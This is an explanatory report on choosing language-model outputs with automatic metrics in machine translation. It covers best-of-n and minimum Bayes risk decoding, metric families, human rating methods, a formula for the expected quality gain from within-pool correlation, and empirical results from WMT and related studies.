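# Choosing a model's output with an automatic metric: how the choice of metric affects quality

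## What does it mean to choose an output with an automatic metric?

A language model can produce many different outputs for the same input, such as several translations of one sentence, and some may well be better than others. Developers can therefore generate a set of outputs, score each with an automatic metric (a program that estimates quality without a human reader), and return only the one with the highest score.

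Researchers call this procedure reranking, and most of what they know about it comes from machine translation, where it is now routine. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent contests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used reranking, either while translating or to build training data. Developers of chat assistants do much the same with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers.

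### The most probable output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input $x$ and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

A model used as a generator defines a probability distribution over every possible output, and a decoding method turns that distribution into a single text. Ancestral sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps a handful of partial outputs, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps only the most probable few for the next step. Greedy decoding and beam search both try to find the single most probable output, called the mode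 of the distribution, without searching every possibility. Neither is sure to find it, because a likely opening can lead only to unlikely continuations.

A model's most probable output can be a bad translation. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) give a German example in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*: "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen." *Mit Ansage* literally means "with announcement", but the idiom means that everyone could see the thing coming. Beam search returned *The outbreak came "with announcement"*, with a log-probability of -2.82. One human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably" and another that it happened "on cue", and the model gave their versions log-probabilities of -18.1 and -18.74. If these are natural logarithms, the model made the literal mistranslation more than four million times as probable as the more probable human version.

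The trouble arises partly because the literal version uses frequent words and the good ones do not, and partly because the probability is split among a sentence's many good translations. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. Between English and German, the distinct translations in those samples covered only 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability on average, and for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, less than 1%. The beam search output, though more probable than the alternatives, appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the English–German sentences. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, illustrate the point with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but anyone who flips the coin 100 times will see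 a near-even mix.

Searching more thoroughly for a model's most probable translation can make the output worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search procedure that finds this translation, called the mode, and ran it on a WMT test set. For more than half of the sentences, the mode was the empty string. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which favors short outputs. Beam search had worked in practice because it usually failed to find the mode.

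Researchers disagree about the cause. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models. Eikema and Aziz attributed much of it to searching for the mode, because random samples from their models matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search outputs diverged from them. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) point to dirty training data and argue that even a perfect model could have a useless mode. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the training examples for a sentence have a blank translation, and that 1,000 good translations share the other 99% equally. A perfect model then gives the blank a probability of 1% and each good translation about 0.1%, so the blank is the mode. Yoshida and colleagues still found degenerate modes in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

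Greedy decoding and narrow beam search are still useful and popular, and Welleck and colleagues cite evidence that beam search does well with language models on translation. But in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) found that, with a seven-billion-parameter translation model, beam search did worse than using a metric to pick from random samples, even when the metric had only ten samples to choose from. The gap is partly due to how the model was trained. After they trained it further so that its probabilities tracked a metric's scores, beam search did about as well as picking from 100 samples. They judged these comparisons with a second metric from the same family as the first, which may have somewhat inflated the scores of the selected outputs.

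### Two ways to choose

Selection starts from a candidate pool, the $n$ outputs that the developer samples for one input. The pool usually contains an output that is better than the average one. Eikema and Aziz scored outputs across six translation directions with METEOR, an older metric that compares a translation with a human one. A single random sample averaged 22.4 and beam search averaged 28.6. When they used the human translation to pick the best of 30 samples, the average rose to 32.0. In real use there is no human translation, so the developer needs another way to find a good candidate.

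The simpler rule is best-of-$n$. A metric $r$ scores each candidate separately, and the rule returns the top one:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,n\}} r(x,y_i)$$

In translation, $r$ is usually a quality estimation (QE) metric, which takes only the source text and the candidate as input. For chat assistants, it is a reward model.

The other rule, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, lets a developer use a metric that needs a reference, that is, a human translation to compare with. Write $u(h,r)$ for the score of candidate $h$ against reference $r$; this is the utility function. Human translators would not all write the same reference, so the ideal choice is the candidate that scores best on average over everything they might write:

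$$h^{\text{best}}=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{r}u(h,r)\,P_{\text{human}}(r\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the candidate pool. Nobody knows $P_{\text{human}}$, so MBR decoding replaces it with the generator's own distribution:

$$h^{\text{model}}=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{y}u(h,y)\,P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)$$

That sum runs over every possible text, and no computer can finish it. The approximation that Eikema and Aziz proposed draws a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of random samples and averages over those:

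$$h^{\text{MBR}}=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}}u(h,y)$$

The samples in $\mathcal{S}$ are pseudo-references, machine outputs used in place of human translations. The developer usually draws one set of samples and uses it both as the pool and as the pseudo-references. The samples don't need to be weighted by probability, because more likely outputs are drawn more often.

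MBR decoding effectively returns the candidate that most resembles the rest, as measured by the utility function. An empty string in the pool does little harm, because it resembles nothing else and gets a low average score. In best-of-$n$, by contrast, a single odd candidate wins if its metric score is too high.

Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, also explain how the rule relates to seeking the mode. If the utility is 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, a candidate's expected utility is its probability, so MBR decoding returns the most probable output. Seeking the mode is therefore MBR decoding with a metric that gives even a perfect paraphrase no credit. Welleck and colleagues note that majority voting on a mathematics problem is another special case, in which the utility is 1 when two solutions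 reach the same final answer.

Both substitutions can go wrong. A poor generator's samples are poor stand-ins for human translations. When Freitag and colleagues repeated their experiment with a generator about a quarter of the size, the gain of MBR decoding over beam search, measured with the same metric used to choose the output, fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. A finite sample also adds random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Freitag and colleagues name two further risks that come from the metric. It may be unreliable when the reference is a clumsy machine output, because it was built for human references. A candidate may also score well even against real human references without people liking it, if selection has found a kind of text the metric wasn't designed for.

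### What the rules cost

For each sentence, best-of-$n$ needs $n$ metric calls. MBR decoding compares every candidate with every pseudo-reference, so it needs about $n^2$ calls if the candidates also serve as the pseudo-references. With 1,000 candidates, best-of-$n$ needs 1,000 calls and MBR needs about a million.

The number of metric calls need not be the square of the pool size, because the pool and the pseudo-references can differ in size. In 2021, Eikema and Aziz compared a pool of 405 candidates, all used as pseudo-references, with a pool of 1,005 candidates and only 100 pseudo-references. The second took 100,500 calls instead of 164,025 and gave better scores on the metric used to choose the output. Freitag and colleagues used only five pseudo-references for a pool of 1,000 and still saw a large improvement over beam search on their metric. They also mixed outputs from their large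 and small generators, and found that a weak candidate pool lowered quality more than weak pseudo-references did. It seems that a rough estimate of each candidate's average score is often good enough, but that the pool must contain a good candidate.

Generating the candidates also takes compute, and with large language models it can take more than scoring them. Chen and colleagues tested two methods that reduce the number of metric calls in MBR decoding but still generate all 512 candidates. On the WMT24 test set, these methods made the whole process at most 5% faster. Their own method generates candidates eight at a time and stops once the best score levels off. At its middle setting, it ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as full MBR decoding and 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as full best-of-$n$ with a QE metric, and most of the automatic scores they checked changed little.

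### Kinds of metric

The oldest metrics in common use measure overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises translations that are too short. chrF counts matching runs of characters, so a word with a different ending still adds something to the score. Both can give a good translation a low score if its wording differs from the reference.

YiSi compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words in context. Two different words with similar meanings can therefore count as a match, but YiSi still aligns the candidate with the reference piece by piece.

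Learned metrics such as BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. They predict a rating directly and can give a high score to a translation whose wording and structure differ from the reference. QE metrics such as CometKiwi work the same way but without a reference, which is why best-of-$n$ can use them.

Reward models come from the training of chat assistants. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, developers usually fit the scores so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

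$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Differences are enough for best-of-$n$ because it only needs to rank the outputs.

The newest family of metrics is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate a text. GEMBA-MQM, for example, prompts a model to mark translation errors much as a professional would. LLM judges are not always better than the smaller trained metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but reference-based metrics beat them on single segments. Choosing from a pool is closer to judging single segments, because the metric has to separate several versions of one segment, all from the same generator.

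### One pool, two winners

An invented example shows how the utility function affects which output is chosen. A generator produces three translations, A, B and C. A and B share most of their wording, and C expresses the same content in other words. A developer runs MBR decoding twice, once with an overlap metric and once with a metric that is sensitive to meaning. To simplify the arithmetic, the developer compares each candidate only with the other two, and the score for a pair is the same in both directions.

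| Pair | Overlap utility | Meaning-based utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Under the overlap utility, A averages (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.50, B averages (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55 and C averages (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25. B has the highest average, and C is far below the other two.

Under the meaning-based utility, A averages (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55, B averages (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.60 and C averages (0.6 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.65, so the output is now C. The generator and the pool are the same in both runs, and only the utility has changed.

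Freitag and colleagues found something similar with real metrics when they ran MBR decoding on English–German pools of 1,000 samples. With sentence-level BLEU as the utility, the chosen translations had an average log-probability of -11.2, almost the same as beam search at -11.5. An overlap metric like BLEU favours the most common wording because it is most likely to match the other samples, so it tends to choose translations close to the most probable output. With the newer of two versions of BLEURT, the average fell to -24.4, and the chosen translations shared far fewer words with the beam search output. Professional raters scored the BLEURT choices as significantly better than beam search.

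### How people rate the result

Judging whether a metric chooses good outputs requires human raters. The metric's own score cannot establish this, because the outputs were chosen for scoring high on it. In translation, most of the evidence comes from two rating methods.

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error in a translation and label it with a category and a severity. A major error usually adds 5 points to the score, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A sentence with one mistranslation that changes the meaning and two awkward phrases would score 7. Lower is better, although WMT (2025) reports the same penalties as negative numbers, so higher is better there. MQM is well regarded largely because of *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which collected MQM annotations for over 100,000 segments from professionals who could see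 the whole document. Crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' results, which casts doubt on earlier findings based on crowd ratings.

MQM is slow and requires trained annotators. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper method, ESA. Annotators mark each faulty stretch of text as minor or major, without categorizing the error, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, where higher is better. One annotator gave 70 to a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that translated "entered" with the verb for typing something in. A translation that turned chard into lard in a sentence about transplanting vegetables got 17.

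Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 12 translation systems and one human translation, which gave 78 pairs to rank. ESA agreed with the existing WMT ratings by MQM experts on 94.9% of the pairs, and so did a new round of MQM. But the WMT experts had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new MQM annotators marked only 0.53 on the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the different groups of annotators. MQM scores are therefore useful for comparing outputs that the same people rated in the same campaign, but they are nearly useless for comparisons between studies.

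In both methods, annotators have usually rated one translation at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a variant in which annotators see several translations of the same document together and score them in steps of five, with a written description for each band. A score of 85 to 100, for example, means the full meaning comes across and the text needs little or no proofreading. WMT (2026) adopted this version for its human ratings. It suits the study of selection fairly well, because the annotator and the metric then have the same task of identifying the best of several versions of a text.

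## How much quality can a metric gain if it only partly agrees with people?

An automatic metric can improve a generator's output even if it often disagrees with people about which candidate is better. The gain depends on how well the metric's scores track quality among the candidates, how much the candidates differ in quality, and how many there are. Under some standard statistical assumptions, the expected gain is the product of three factors, one for each of these.

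### Deriving the gain

For one input's candidate pool, let $V$ be a candidate's true quality, meaning the average score a large panel of careful raters would give it, and let $U$ be its metric score. Across the outputs the generator might produce for this input, $V$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $U$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Suppose that $U$ and $V$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average quality at a given metric score rises linearly with that score.

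Rescale the metric scores to $Z_i=(U_i-m)/s$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quality of candidate $i$ then splits into a part that the metric predicts and a remainder:

$$V_i=\mu+\rho\sigma Z_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. Joint normality also makes it independent of $Z_i$. Best-of-$n$ goes by metric scores alone, so it returns the candidate with the largest $Z$, and a large $Z$ carries no information about $\varepsilon$. The winner's remainder is therefore still zero on average, which leaves

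$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}]=\mu+\rho\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i Z_i\right]=\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,M(n)$$

A candidate picked at random has expected quality $\mu$, so selection gains $\rho\,\sigma\,M(n)$. Here $M(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal variables:

$$M(n)=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For $n=2$ the integral equals $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 0.56. The table gives larger values, along with the gain for a weak metric and for a better one, in units of $\sigma$.

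| Candidates $n$ | $M(n)$ | Gain at $\rho=0.3$ | Gain at $\rho=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

*Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) proves the same result geometrically. Each candidate is a random vector whose true reward depends on how far it extends in one fixed direction, but the selector chooses by how far it extends in a different direction. The cosine of the angle between the two directions corresponds to $\rho$, and the chosen candidate's expected reward is this cosine multiplied by what a perfect selector would get.

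### What follows from the formula

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the candidates for a sentence average 75 on the 0–100 ESA scale with a standard deviation of 10, and that the metric's correlation with quality is 0.3. Choosing the best of eight by this metric raises expected quality to 75 + 0.3 × 10 × 1.42, about 79.3. A perfect metric would raise it to 89.2. The weak metric gives 30% of the possible gain. This share equals the correlation, $\rho$, so it is the same for any pool size.

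Improving the metric usually raises quality more than enlarging the pool. Doubling $\rho$ doubles the gain, while going from 128 candidates to 1,000 increases it by only a quarter, because $M(n)$ grows slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for large $n$. A metric with a correlation of 0.6 gains as much from 12 candidates as a metric with a correlation of 0.3 gains from 1,000.

If the candidates are all equally good, $\sigma$ is zero and there is nothing to gain. A narrow pool is also harder to rank. Suppose that the metric score is true quality plus random error with standard deviation $\nu$. Then

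$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\nu^2}}$$

and the gain is $\sigma^2M(n)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$. With an error of 10 points, shrinking the spread in quality from 20 points to 5 cuts the correlation from 0.89 to 0.45 and the gain by a factor of eight. The same metric can thus be very useful on a weak, erratic generator and nearly useless on a consistent one, without having changed at all.

The winner's metric score will also usually overstate its quality. Suppose the metric in the ESA example gives scores with the same mean and spread as true quality. The best of eight then has an expected metric score of 89.2, about ten points above its expected true quality of 79.3. This happens because candidates reach the top partly through quality and partly through metric errors in their favor. In general the overstatement, measured from the pool average, is $(s-\rho\sigma)M(n)$, where $s$ is the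 spread of the metric's scores, so it grows with the pool. It disappears only if the developer recalibrates the metric so that $s$ is exactly $\rho\sigma$.

### What the derivation assumes

The candidates must be independent draws from one distribution, as they are in ordinary random sampling. Repeatedly asking a model to revise its previous translation doesn't meet this condition, because each candidate depends on the one before.

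The formula also applies to only one input at a time. Over many inputs, the average gain is $M(n)$ times the average of the product $\rho\sigma$. A metric that raises quality on average may still lower it on inputs where its correlation is negative.

Joint normality makes expected quality rise linearly with the metric score, and it also determines the size of the largest metric score. Real scales break both conditions to some extent. ESA scores stop at 100, so in a pool of nearly perfect translations, even the best can be only slightly better than the average. Many metrics also give different candidates the same score, and the selection rule must then break the tie at random.

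The straight line is hardest to defend at extreme scores, which are the ones selected from a large pool. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, assume that a reward model approximates true quality only on typical outputs. A larger pool contains more atypical outputs, so the real gain can shrink or reverse as $n$ grows.

The formula is only a rough guide for MBR decoding. A candidate's expected utility can replace $U$, but when the candidates also serve as pseudo-references, their scores depend on one another.

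### Correlation within the pool

The $\rho$ in the formula is the within-pool correlation, computed over candidates for the same input. Researchers often publish a different figure, the correlation between metric scores and human scores across all outputs for all inputs. That overall correlation can be high for a metric that is useless for selection. Almost all outputs are good when the input is easy and poor when it is hard, so a metric that measures only the difficulty of the input will correlate with human scores across the whole dataset, even though it gives every candidate in a pool the same score.

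A metric's correlation with quality can be much lower among answers to the same prompt than across all answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares the two on 5,000 prompts to chat assistants. Each prompt had four answers: two from one Llama model, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the dataset's quality labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts.

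Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the quality labels and 74% in GPT-5's scores. These shares imply that agreement about individual answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about prompts contributed the rest. A judge that gave every answer its prompt's average label would reach an overall correlation of 0.9, the square root of 0.81, but couldn't choose between two answers to the same prompt.

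Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores recovered 21.0% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. This is fairly close to the normal model's prediction of 27%, which equals the within-prompt correlation. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs from the same prompt. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

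Asking GPT-5 to compare answers instead of scoring them separately removed most of the ties. Landesberg gave it both answers at once, for 7,000 pairs, and asked which was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and selection recovered 61.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.1%. On the pairs where GPT-5's separate scores had tied but the labels differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so separate scoring had evidently hidden some of the signal. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, and choosing from two answers is easier than choosing from four. In a stricter test with four answers, comparison did not always help.

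### Ranking systems and ranking translations

Many published results for translation metrics concern a different task, ranking whole translation systems. This is much easier because errors on single sentences cancel out over a test set. Suppose system A is on average 2 points better than system B, and the difference in their metric scores on any one sentence is those 2 points plus random error with a standard deviation of 20. On a single sentence, the metric scores A higher only about 54% of the time. Averaged over 400 sentences, the error's standard deviation shrinks to 1 point, and the metric scores A higher about 98% of the time. Selecting outputs requires a separate choice for each input, so averaging doesn't make those choices more accurate.

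The annual WMT evaluation tasks measure both abilities. System-level results use soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric's results match the human raters' on which system in each pair is better, and with what confidence. For single segments, the 2025 measure was how often a metric ordered two translations of the same source text as people did, with credit for correctly identifying ties. The 2026 measure was the correlation between the difference in two translations' metric scores and the difference in their human scores, for translations that annotators had seen on the same screen. The two segment columns below are therefore on different scales. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and cover 14 language pairs. The 2026 figures cover eight translation directions and come from that year's official findings, as reprinted in *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report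 on a family of translation models from Tencent.

| Metric | Needs a reference | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 | – | – |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
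| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were among the best metrics at ranking systems, but on segments they scored below chrF, a simple overlap metric. Claude 4 scored only 0.352, which may be worse than random guessing. The organisers included a control metric that uses only the source text and so gives all its translations the same score. It got 0.193, presumably because it scored every pair as a tie and was right only when the human scores tied too. If so, people tied on about 19% of pairs, and guessing at random without ever predicting a tie would score about 0.40. Claude 4 may have lost points by giving many translations the same round number, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test. Lavie found no firm explanation for the older metrics' strong results, but noted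 that the source texts were unusually difficult and as long as paragraphs.

chrF and YiSi-1, the metrics that did best at the segment level in 2025, both need a human reference, so developers can't use them for best-of-$n$. They may also do worse in MBR decoding, which would replace the human references with machine-made pseudo-references. chrF's system-level correlation was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor human references than in those with good ones.

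By 2026 language models led at both levels. On segments, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were well ahead of chrF and COMET-22, even without references. Changes in the task may explain part of this. In 2026 WMT showed annotators three translations at once, which probably made the differences between human scores more consistent, and the references were corrected or automatically selected machine translations. Still, CometKiwi-22, a quality estimation (QE) metric that also uses no references, came far behind the language models on the same data.

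Learned metrics are also at a disadvantage in these contests because some translation systems are built to score well on them. When the 2025 organisers left out the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed. Averaging over more sentences cannot remove this error, because the metric scores the same systems too high every time.

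### Comparing translations in pairs

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) at the University of Amsterdam tested selection directly, using pools of eight translations, in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They took paragraph-length texts whose translations people had rated for WMT in 2025, 198 from English to Chinese and 200 from English to Russian. For each text, they drew eight translations at random from the outputs of up to 18 systems. They used ESA scores as the human ranking, averaging them where a translation had several annotators.

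They compared best-of-$n$ selection by learned QE metrics from the CometKiwi and MetricX families with selection by a language model acting as a pairwise judge. They gave the judge the source text and two translations and asked which was more accurate and natural, allowing a tie. A win counted 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the translation with the highest total won. Such judges tend to favour a translation for its position in the prompt, so the researchers had each pair judged twice, once in each order. With eight candidates, this takes 56 calls.

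Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement with the human ranking. It is the share of pairs that a metric or judge orders as people do, minus the share it orders the other way. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and random guessing scores about zero. The table shows the judge and the metric with the highest $\tau$, along with others that were better at finding the single best translation.

| Metric or judge | Chinese, $\tau$ | Chinese, best one found | Russian, $\tau$ | Russian, best one found |
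|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning | 23.1% | 17.7% | 30.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 22.6% | 22.2% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 10.3% | 21.2% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 5.2% | 14.1% | 8.6% | about 12.5% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL | 2.3% | 18.2% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Random choice | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the learned metrics fail completely on these pools. This is nearly true for ranking all eight translations. The best metric for Chinese had a $\tau$ of 5.2%, so it ordered roughly 53% of pairs correctly. The best judge had a $\tau$ of 23.1%.

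Selection, though, depends only on the top of the ranking, where the gap for Chinese was much smaller. GPT-5.4 found the best translation for 22.2% of the texts and MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL for 18.2%, a difference of eight texts out of 198. Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning had the highest $\tau$ but found the best translation slightly less often than MetricX. With so few texts, these differences could easily be due to chance. For Russian, the judges were clearly better, finding the best translation for up to 37.0% of the texts, compared with at most 17.5% for the metrics.

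Ties also distort the comparison by $\tau$. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned no clear preference on 62% of the Chinese pairs, and each tie counts as zero. Its $\tau$ was therefore less than half that of the newer Gemini. But when the votes were added up over all pairs, it found the best translation more often than the newer model did, so weak preferences can apparently combine into a useful ranking.

### From Kendall's τ to a predicted gain

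If $U$ and $V$ are jointly normal, a simple formula turns Kendall's $\tau$ into the correlation that the gain depends on:

$$\rho=\sin\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)$$

For Chinese, the best metric's $\tau$ of 0.052 converts to a correlation of about 0.08, and the best judge's $\tau$ of 0.231 converts to about 0.355. Multiplying these correlations by $M(8)=1.42$ gives predicted gains of 0.12 and 0.51 standard deviations of quality. For Russian, the predicted gains are about 0.19 for the best metric and 0.66 for the best judge. If the translations in a pool had a standard deviation of 10 ESA points, choosing with the judge would add about 5 points for Chinese, and choosing with the metric would add about 1.

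This calculation is idealised, because the relationship between $\tau$ and $\rho$ does not hold exactly when there are ties, and ESA scores are not normally distributed. The Chinese results depart from it. A judge with a correlation of 0.355 should find the best of eight translations about a quarter of the time, but the judge with the highest $\tau$ found it 17.7% of the time. The difference in quality between choosing with a metric and choosing with a judge may therefore be smaller for Chinese than the predicted gains suggest. Wu and colleagues did not report the average human score of the translations that each method chose, which would have shown whether it is.

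Noise in the human ratings, by contrast, lowers a metric's measured correlation. If the random error in the ratings is as large as the true spread in quality, even a perfect metric will correlate with them at only 0.71. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professionals scored three translations of each of 217 Chinese and English texts. Experts revised those scores to produce a final ranking, yet the professionals agreed with it on only 54.7% of pairs on average. A metric's low correlation with one or two raters is therefore partly due to errors in their ratings, and its correlation with true quality is probably higher.

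The 2026 WMT results would support a much more optimistic estimate, but they correlate differences in metric scores with differences in human scores, which gives heavy weight to translations that differ greatly in quality. Nearly any metric can distinguish a broken translation from a good one. Kendall's $\tau$ instead gives a one-point difference as much weight as a fifty-point difference. In the normal model, the WMT correlation equals $\rho$, so choosing from a pool of eight with Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 0.736, would gain about 1.05 standard deviations, and with CometKiwi-22, at 0.426, about 0.61.

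Both sets of results come from pools that mixed the outputs of several systems, whereas developers usually choose among samples from one model. The systems differ in quality and style, and some may have been tuned on the metrics under test. Samples from one model have no such differences between systems for a judge to detect, and their quality probably varies less, which would lower both $\sigma$ and $\rho$. The metric also doesn't have to compare a tuned system with an untuned one, which might help learned metrics in particular. The advantage of pairwise judges over learned metrics could therefore be larger or smaller when all eight candidates come from the same model.

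## How much does changing the metric change the quality that people see?

Changing the metric can affect human ratings more than switching from beam search to MBR decoding does. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which Freitag and colleagues changed only the metric used as the utility function and had professional translators rate the results. All the candidates came from one model, so the pool's size and spread in quality were the same for every metric, and any difference in the ratings came from how each metric ranked the candidates.

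### One generator, five utilities

The generator was a translation model with 375 million parameters, trained on about 57 million English–German sentence pairs. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence in a WMT news test set from 2021 and ran MBR decoding with five utilities: sentence-level BLEU, chrF, YiSi and two versions of BLEURT. Nine professional translators, four for English–German and five for German–English, marked the errors using MQM, in which a major error usually adds 5 points and lower scores are better.

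An asterisk in the table marks a score significantly better than beam search's. The last two columns show how common the wording was, for English–German only.

| Output | English–German errors | German–English errors | Log-probability | Overlap with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 | -11.5 | – |
| MBR, BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 | -11.2 | 77.0 |
| MBR, chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 | -13.2 | 69.8 |
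| MBR, YiSi | 2.445 | 0.307 | -11.4 | 71.9 |
| MBR, BLEURT v0.1 | 1.571* | 0.302 | -18.7 | 50.6 |
| MBR, BLEURT v0.2 | 1.661* | 0.272 | -24.4 | 39.8 |
| Human translation | 0.388* | 0.447 | -38.0 | 33.9 |

For English–German, BLEURT v0.1 lowered the error score by 23% compared with beam search, which amounts to one fewer major error in every eleven sentences. BLEURT v0.2 lowered it by 18%. These were the only significant improvements among the five utilities. Raters found more errors with chrF and YiSi than with beam search. The best and worst utilities were 0.874 points apart, nearly twice the gap between beam search and the best utility.

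For German–English, beam search already had a low error score of 0.345, so selection had little left to improve. BLEURT v0.2 again did well, with an error score 21% lower than beam search's, but the difference was only 0.073 points and was not significant. The human translation had the worst score because it contained critical errors.

For English–German, much of the improvement with BLEURT v0.2 was in word choice. Major errors involving terms that did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98. Awkward phrasing fell from 66 to 46, mistranslations from 70 to 58, and omissions from 18 to 7.

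### Common wording and rare wording

Overlap metrics tend to give higher scores to common wording, and this effect is visible in the log-probabilities. Translations chosen with BLEU, chrF and YiSi were about as probable as the beam search output, while those chosen with either version of BLEURT were far less probable.

Freitag and colleagues also used BLEU to measure how much wording two translations shared, on a scale where 100 means identical. Compared with beam search output, the translations chosen with BLEU scored 77.0, those chosen with BLEURT v0.2 scored 39.8, and the human translation scored 33.9. The BLEURT translations therefore differed from beam search almost as much as the human translation did. They shared less wording with the human translation than beam search did, scoring only 24.6 against it, but raters counted fewer errors in them.

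YiSi and BLEURT both use a neural network, but the translations chosen with YiSi resembled those chosen with BLEU, so the neural network is not what set BLEURT apart. YiSi still matches the two texts piece by piece, which gives the most common phrasing the best chance of a match.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of BLEURT's training on human ratings, because BLEURT and YiSi also use different underlying language models. YiSi used a multilingual model for German and an English-only model for English. This may be why it did worst for translation into German but beat beam search for translation into English.

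### Three conditions for success

The risks that Freitag and colleagues named imply that MBR decoding works only if the samples resemble human translations, the metric can handle poor pseudo-references, and people like the highest-scoring outputs.

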